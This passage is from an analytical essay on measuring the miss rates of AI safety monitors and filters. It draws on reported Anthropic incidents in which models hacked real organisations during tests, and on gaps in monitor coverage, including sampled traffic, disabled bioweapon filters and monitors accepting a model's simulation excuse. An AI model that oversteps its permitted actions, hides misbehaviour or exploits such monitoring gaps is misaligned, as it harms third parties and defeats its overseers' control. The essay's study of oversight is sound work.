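Developers could also count near misses, which are more common than missed catastrophes. Industrial engineers have long studied near misses, such as two aircraft almost colliding. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes an old assumption in the nuclear and chemical industries that only chance separates near misses from accidents. If that were true, and one near miss in 1,000 became an accident, halving the near misses would halve the accidents.

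Workplace injury records are a reason for caution. A study published by the American Society of Safety Professionals confirmed that minor injuries are more common than serious ones. But its researchers also assessed 571 reports of less serious cases and found that only a small share could have become serious. The Safety Mag describes another study that found different underlying causes for minor and serious injuries, and quotes an expert who pointed out that stopping people from bumping into each other in the hallway will not prevent deaths.

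Developers of an AI model might use recipes for a common poison as a milder stand-in for nerve agent recipes. If the model produced ten million of these poison recipes a year, developers could gather enough cases to test for five nines. The resulting miss rate would apply to nerve agents only if both kinds of recipe were equally hard to detect. Developers could infer almost nothing from it about how often the detector misses sabotaged code.

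Estimating π from the rate of milder harms requires a stable ratio between milder harms and catastrophes. Training could easily change this ratio by removing the milder harms, which developers see often, and leaving the catastrophes. A deceptive model might also avoid minor misbehaviour so that it doesn't attract attention.

To predict the rates of milder failures before a release, OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's last answer with one from the new model, and counts the undesired answers. It then checks the forecast against live traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that even these rates often varied more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. According to AlgeriaTech News, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of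 1.5, and the method cannot reliably find behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. The catastrophes in the running example are 5,000 times rarer than that.

A closer precursor is a catastrophic output that gets past one layer of a detector and is stopped by the next. Suppose this happens ten times a year. If the second layer misses one in 1,000 of the catastrophes that reach it, about 0.01 a year get past both, which is the tolerated rate. But developers would have to measure the second layer's miss rate on outputs that got past the first. Ten catches in a row put the upper bound on that rate at 26%. Since the ten catches don't include catastrophes that passed both layers, the expected number of misses could still be about 3.5 a year.

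Road-safety researchers use a method that does not need a fixed ratio. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that a count of near misses alone does not give the risk of a crash. Researchers instead measure how close vehicles came to colliding, fit a curve to the closest encounters, and extend it to the point of collision. This method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that Jones and colleagues used to forecast a model's worst prompts.

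For a detector, the equivalent of distance is how far above the threshold a catastrophe scored. Suppose a detector scores outputs from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 20. Of 1,000 confirmed catastrophes, 100 scored below 60, ten below 50 and one below 40. The share falls tenfold with each ten-point drop in score, so if the trend continues, one catastrophe in 100,000 would score below 20 and be missed. Developers would have an estimate of five nines from only 1,000 cases.

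*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states that such an extrapolation assumes the process is smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed. The distance between two cars shrinks gradually before they collide, but a catastrophe in the detector's blind spot can score 5 even if no similar case has scored 25 or 30. Because all 1,000 confirmed catastrophes were found through flags, the scores would show the same reassuring trend even if the detector had missed 1,000 others.

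## What deployed monitors have found

In 2026, Anthropic published the results of two very large searches through its records, along with test figures for a monitor that reads live conversations. Both searches followed failures that had gone unnoticed for months, so they show how detectors fail in deployment.

### Models that attacked real systems

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In one kind of test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. The instructions say it has no internet access, but in some tests built by an outside partner, a configuration error left the internet open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a model then broke into the systems of real organisations.

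In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Both incidents were rare, serious and hidden in a very large amount of harmless work, though neither was a catastrophe in the sense used here.

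Anthropic's routine monitoring did not find the incidents the company later reported. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, the earliest of the incidents it first reported had gone undetected for about three months. The letter objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its systems would ever have caught them.

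The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts (full records of a model's work) from tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company noticed that the scan had left out a set of tests with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in this incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password on a stranger's machine and used it to gain administrator access.

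The scan therefore found three of the four known incidents, a recall of 75%. It missed the fourth because nobody had given it the right transcripts. A laboratory test of the scan, however large, would not have revealed this problem, because the testers would have supplied the transcripts themselves.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

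### What four out of four implies

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, or 8.3 × 10^-9, about eight times the base rate in the running example. Even if the search missed nothing, the true rate could still be between about 2 × 10^-9 and 2 × 10^-8 by chance alone. A transcript is also a much larger unit than a chat reply. The runs with incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If an average transcript contained 100 actions, and one action in each incident did the harm, the rate per action would be about 10^-10.

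The rate depends even more on which transcripts one counts. Among the 141,000 in the first scan, it was one in 47,000. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. So a model can have a very low average rate of harmful behaviour and still misbehave most of the time in one unusual situation. Anthropic's tests before release had not included the situation in this incident, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

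Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of high recall because the sample is so small. If the four were independent draws from all such incidents, the 95% lower bound on recall would be 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 53%, which is 0.3 nines.

Even that bound holds only if the known incidents did not shape the search, and they almost certainly did. Anthropic knew about all four before the search began. In each, a model had reached the internet by mistake, and the first stage of the search looked for signs of that. The four incidents are also not independent, because they came from tests built by the same partner. Finding them again showed that the search worked on cases like the ones it was designed around. For the same reason, the overlap between the two searches cannot be used for a capture-recapture estimate.

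Relying on web addresses in the first stage was sensible because Anthropic was looking for break-ins over the internet, but the search provides little evidence about other kinds of harm. A model that quietly sabotaged Anthropic's own code, for example, might leave no web address in the transcript, and the first stage would then miss it. To demonstrate 99% recall for break-ins alone, Anthropic would need about 300 known incidents, and the search would have to find all of them. At one incident per 120 million transcripts, 300 incidents would require 36 billion transcripts.

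The search also depended heavily on Claude's judgement. The first stage escalated 2.3 million transcripts for each incident, or 9.2 million in total. Reading them all at 90 minutes each would have taken about 6,900 people a year.

### Trying new monitors on old incidents

Anthropic has since tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from the first scan. The bounds in the table treat these incidents as independent draws, which is a generous assumption.

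| Monitor | Incidents caught | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking filters from Claude Fable 5 | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Filters that block dangerous actions by coding agents | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| New offline monitors | 2 of 3 | 14% |

Anthropic also says that its new live blocking monitors catch such behaviour "reliably", but gives no count. The models ran without the usual hacking filters, as is standard in these tests, so the first row shows what the filters could have done if they had been on.

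The offline monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but they missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. The monitor accepted the claim and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

The same biased reasoning caused errors in both the model and its monitor, which is the kind of shared failure that aircraft regulators worry about. The detector's average miss rate then matters little, because the detector fails on the same outputs that the model gets wrong.

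In the same investigation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the preceding reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A second monitor given the actions but not the reasoning might therefore catch what the first one misses. The first would still be needed, because reasoning can also expose a problem. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise allowed this.

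People also misjudged the incidents at first. In its July report, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to a simulation. After rerunning the models from various points with altered evidence and examining their internal activity, the company decided it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now classes the behaviour as misalignment, meaning that the models acted against their developer's intentions. If reviewers had labelled these transcripts in July to test a misalignment detector, some of the labels would have been wrong.

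### How much internal traffic the monitors read

Anthropic also monitors the AI agents that its own staff use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the system, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises and criticises the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor reads what the model writes, including its reasoning, in all traffic from the most common agent software and in 5% of some other traffic where the model uses tools. Another reads both sides of the exchange, but only for a quarter of the actions that might have an impact. The monitors read 0.2% of the remaining internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

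A monitor that reads a quarter of the relevant actions misses at least three-quarters of them, but it can still reveal that a model tends to misbehave. If the model misbehaves three times, the monitor has a 58% chance of reading at least one instance. In the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the model would have to misbehave about 350 times for the monitor to have a 50% chance of reading one. Anthropic's argument relies on such repetition. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that the monitors would catch it at least once. The argument is much weaker for a harm that requires only one action.

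A second stage then removes common kinds of false flag and summarises the rest, so that researchers can read about 50 agent records a week. It cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, which adds 2.3 nines of specificity. But in two of Anthropic's evaluations, it discarded more than half of the true positives. Even if the first stage had caught every case in those evaluations, the combined recall would have been below 50%. Developers who measured only the first stage would have missed this loss.

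Mowshowitz considers this acceptable if the second stage loses true positives roughly at random, because the monitors would still catch enough cases to reveal a problem. It would be far worse if the losses followed a pattern that a model could learn. Anthropic admits that a model that understood its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. When the company asked Mythos 5 to guess the most important weaknesses, the model did not name these. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model planning to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also warns that its models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe.

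The monitors skip steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps cannot do harm. Mowshowitz objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to try to persuade a user, and proposes giving every output at least a small random chance of review. This would require little extra review. It would find very few single catastrophes, for the same reasons that random samples of live traffic are weak, but a model could no longer be certain that an output would go unreviewed.

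### 133 million exchanges without filters

The other search concerned biological weapons. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk with its models and rate the answers. Its weapons filters, introduced in May 2025, did not run on any of this traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which recounts what the *Risk Report* disclosed.

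The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so there was no record to alert anyone that the filters were missing. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

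To check whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | |
| Contractors paid to provoke harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
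| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review flagged about one in 111,000 exchanges, if each flagged transcript counts as one exchange. The weapons filters on live traffic flag one in 2,000, and at that rate the review would have raised about 66,500 flags. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of users differ and a transcript can contain many exchanges. The low flag rate may mean that Sonnet 5 is more precise than the filters, but it could also come from a high threshold, which would have made the staff's work easier and lowered recall.

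The Next Web's account doesn't mention anyone reading unflagged transcripts. Without such a review, the staff's findings provide some information about the flags but no upper bound on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Sonnet 5 also screened people's requests, and some monitors in Karne's experiments did badly on indirectly worded requests.

A random sample would not have helped much, though. If staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found none harmful, up to 133,000 harmful ones could have remained. To rule out ten or more, they would have had to read 34 million exchanges.

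Contractors hired to provoke harmful answers gave Anthropic better evidence. If the company can count all the transcripts in which they asked for dangerous biology, the share that Sonnet 5 flagged estimates its recall. Missing none of 1,000 such transcripts would put the miss rate at no more than 0.3%, or at least 2.5 nines of recall. That bound would apply only to requests like theirs, and a contractor secretly looking for a weapon would probably have worded requests more carefully.

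### A detector that is switched off

A detector that is not running misses everything. Let a be the share of catastrophic outputs that occur where and when the detector is running, and m₀ its miss rate on those. The overall miss rate is then

m = (1 − a) + a·m₀,

which is never below 1 − a. Like a blind spot, an outage sets a floor that no improvement in the detector's judgement can lower.

In the running example, ten million unscreened outputs, or about five minutes of traffic, would use up the year's allowance of 0.01 misses. The contractors' 133 million exchanges would contain an expected 0.13 catastrophes, 13 times that allowance.

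At the running example's volume, those 133 million would still be only about 0.015% of eleven months' outputs, so the filters would have been running on the other 99.985%. If catastrophes were spread evenly across outputs, an otherwise perfect filter with this gap would have 3.8 nines. But they probably wouldn't be, because anyone who learned of the gap would have had good reason to use it. If someone sought out the gap and got just one of the year's 1,000 catastrophic outputs through it, the filter would have at most three nines.

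Anthropic did not know about this outage when it published its first risk report in February 2026, so the report could not account for it. The report also had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since changed its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

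That admission matters more for the number of nines than the gap itself. In the running example, even a 1% chance of another gap that lets through 1% of catastrophic outputs adds 0.1 expected misses a year, ten times the tolerated rate. Testing the detector on more cases would not reduce those expected misses.

Developers could look for gaps by regularly sending a known harmful request down every route to the model and checking that the monitor flags it. To keep an outage of the whole system within five minutes, they would have to run this check more often than that. It would have exposed the contractor gap on the first day if the list of routes had included the contractors' platforms.

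Developers may not know about every route to their models. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, and the company closed the route the same day. The key had worked for several weeks and would not have appeared on any list of approved routes. For about two weeks, it also gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without blocking filters for biology.

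### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic's monitor for live conversations has run since June 2026 on every Claude model released since Fable 5. According to Business Today, Claude judges each conversation immediately after writing an answer. It records whether the conversation involves potential harm, the kind and urgency of that harm, and whether Claude refused. Users do not see this self-assessment, which doesn't block anything but can send a conversation for further investigation.

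On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a slower classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%. A 22% miss rate is 0.7 nines, and a 6% miss rate is 1.2 nines. If the 94% applied to catastrophes, the monitor would miss 60 of the 1,000 a year in the running example, which is 6,000 times the tolerated number.

These figures measure relative recall, so the true recall could well be lower. It would be 72% instead of 78% if the slower classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment caught a fifth of those the classifier missed. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor may miss harmful activity, especially when a user tries to get around it.

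The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that in another test, researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still caught 90% of them. One nine is a good result for a monitor of this kind on categories left out of this data. But a language model's other training data includes a great deal of text about fraud and hacking, so neither was really new to it.

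The monitor's main advantage is that it needs little compute. Each assessment takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to compute, while an earlier Anthropic system added about 24%. The monitor can therefore read traffic that a more compute-intensive one would only sample. Business Today reports that self-assessment runs on "a large portion" of Claude's traffic. If that portion were 90% and catastrophes were spread evenly across all traffic, a monitor with 94% recall on the traffic it reads would catch about 85% of all catastrophes.

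Self-assessment may be unreliable because the model is grading its own work. If Claude gives a dangerous answer because it misunderstood the request, it may well misunderstand the conversation again when it assesses it. In the investigation of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic designed self-assessment mainly to find users who misuse Claude, and the problem may be small for that purpose. But when the harm comes from the model itself, the monitor could fail in the same cases as the model.

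In August alone, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse material connected to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. Misuse on this scale is easy to find, because a monitor that caught only one incident in 1,000 would still have raised about 100 flags on that customer. The chance of catching a persistent user can therefore be far higher than the recall per conversation, but a monitor has only one chance to catch someone who needs a single answer.

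The number of discoveries also depends on what the detectors were built to recognise. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. In 84% of them, software had matched an image to a database of known material. A classifier for new material accounted for 13%. Nobody has a comparable database of catastrophic outputs, so a catastrophe detector has to rely entirely on methods like the classifier. The number of reports doesn't measure how much either method missed.

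### What other companies have disclosed

Other developers have published less. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an October 2026 publication in which OpenAI tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them, which makes it a better test than one using ordinary misuse prompts. Google reports safety evaluations of its Gemini models and attacks on them by specialist teams, but these test the models rather than the monitors that watch them in use. The Next Web concluded in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures.

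A company that doesn't search its transcripts will have no incidents to report from them, so Anthropic's disclosures from its search of 481 million transcripts don't show that its monitoring is worse than its competitors'. Without similar disclosures from other companies, nobody can say whether an eleven-month gap, or a monitor that accepts a model's excuses, is typical of the industry.

An outside evaluator can learn more than companies publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their organisations. Anthropic also let a METR staff member attack its internal monitoring. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz found this comforting at first but changed his mind, because it means the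 known weaknesses are worse than anything a skilled attacker discovered.

### METR's judgement of Anthropic's evidence

The August *Risk Report* rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic says its arguments probably still support "very low", but it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after the hacking incidents. Neither rating has a number attached, so they can't be converted into a tolerated rate or a count of nines.

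*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of that rating. METR's best guess was that the risk was low. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

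METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed parts of it, but METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusion changed. An instance of Mythos 5 that Anthropic asked to review the report reached a similar view on one point. It found the misalignment section largely faithful, but called one part of the report "more reassuring than the full record supports".

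Anthropic says it cannot publish everything, because some details would help attackers and others are commercially sensitive. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. METR is also investigating the four hacking incidents under a separate agreement. With employee-like access, evaluators could check what outsiders cannot, such as which traffic the monitors skip and how many true positives the second stage discards. They could also plant test cases without warning the staff who run the monitors. But they would still have no more real catastrophes to test the monitors on.

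Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record on biological weapons in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that very low false negatives require significant false positives, and that the company accepts losing customers in biomedical research. He added that it had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. The lost customers are good evidence that Anthropic chose a strict threshold, and the blocked attempts show that the danger is real. Neither provides a miss rate, because the attempts Anthropic knows about are mostly those its safeguards caught.

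Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the "low" rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. In the formula for the required miss rate, limited ability lowers the base rate π but doesn't change the detector's miss rate m. A more capable successor could therefore have a higher π, and so a higher chance of a missed catastrophe, even if Anthropic's monitors worked as well as before.
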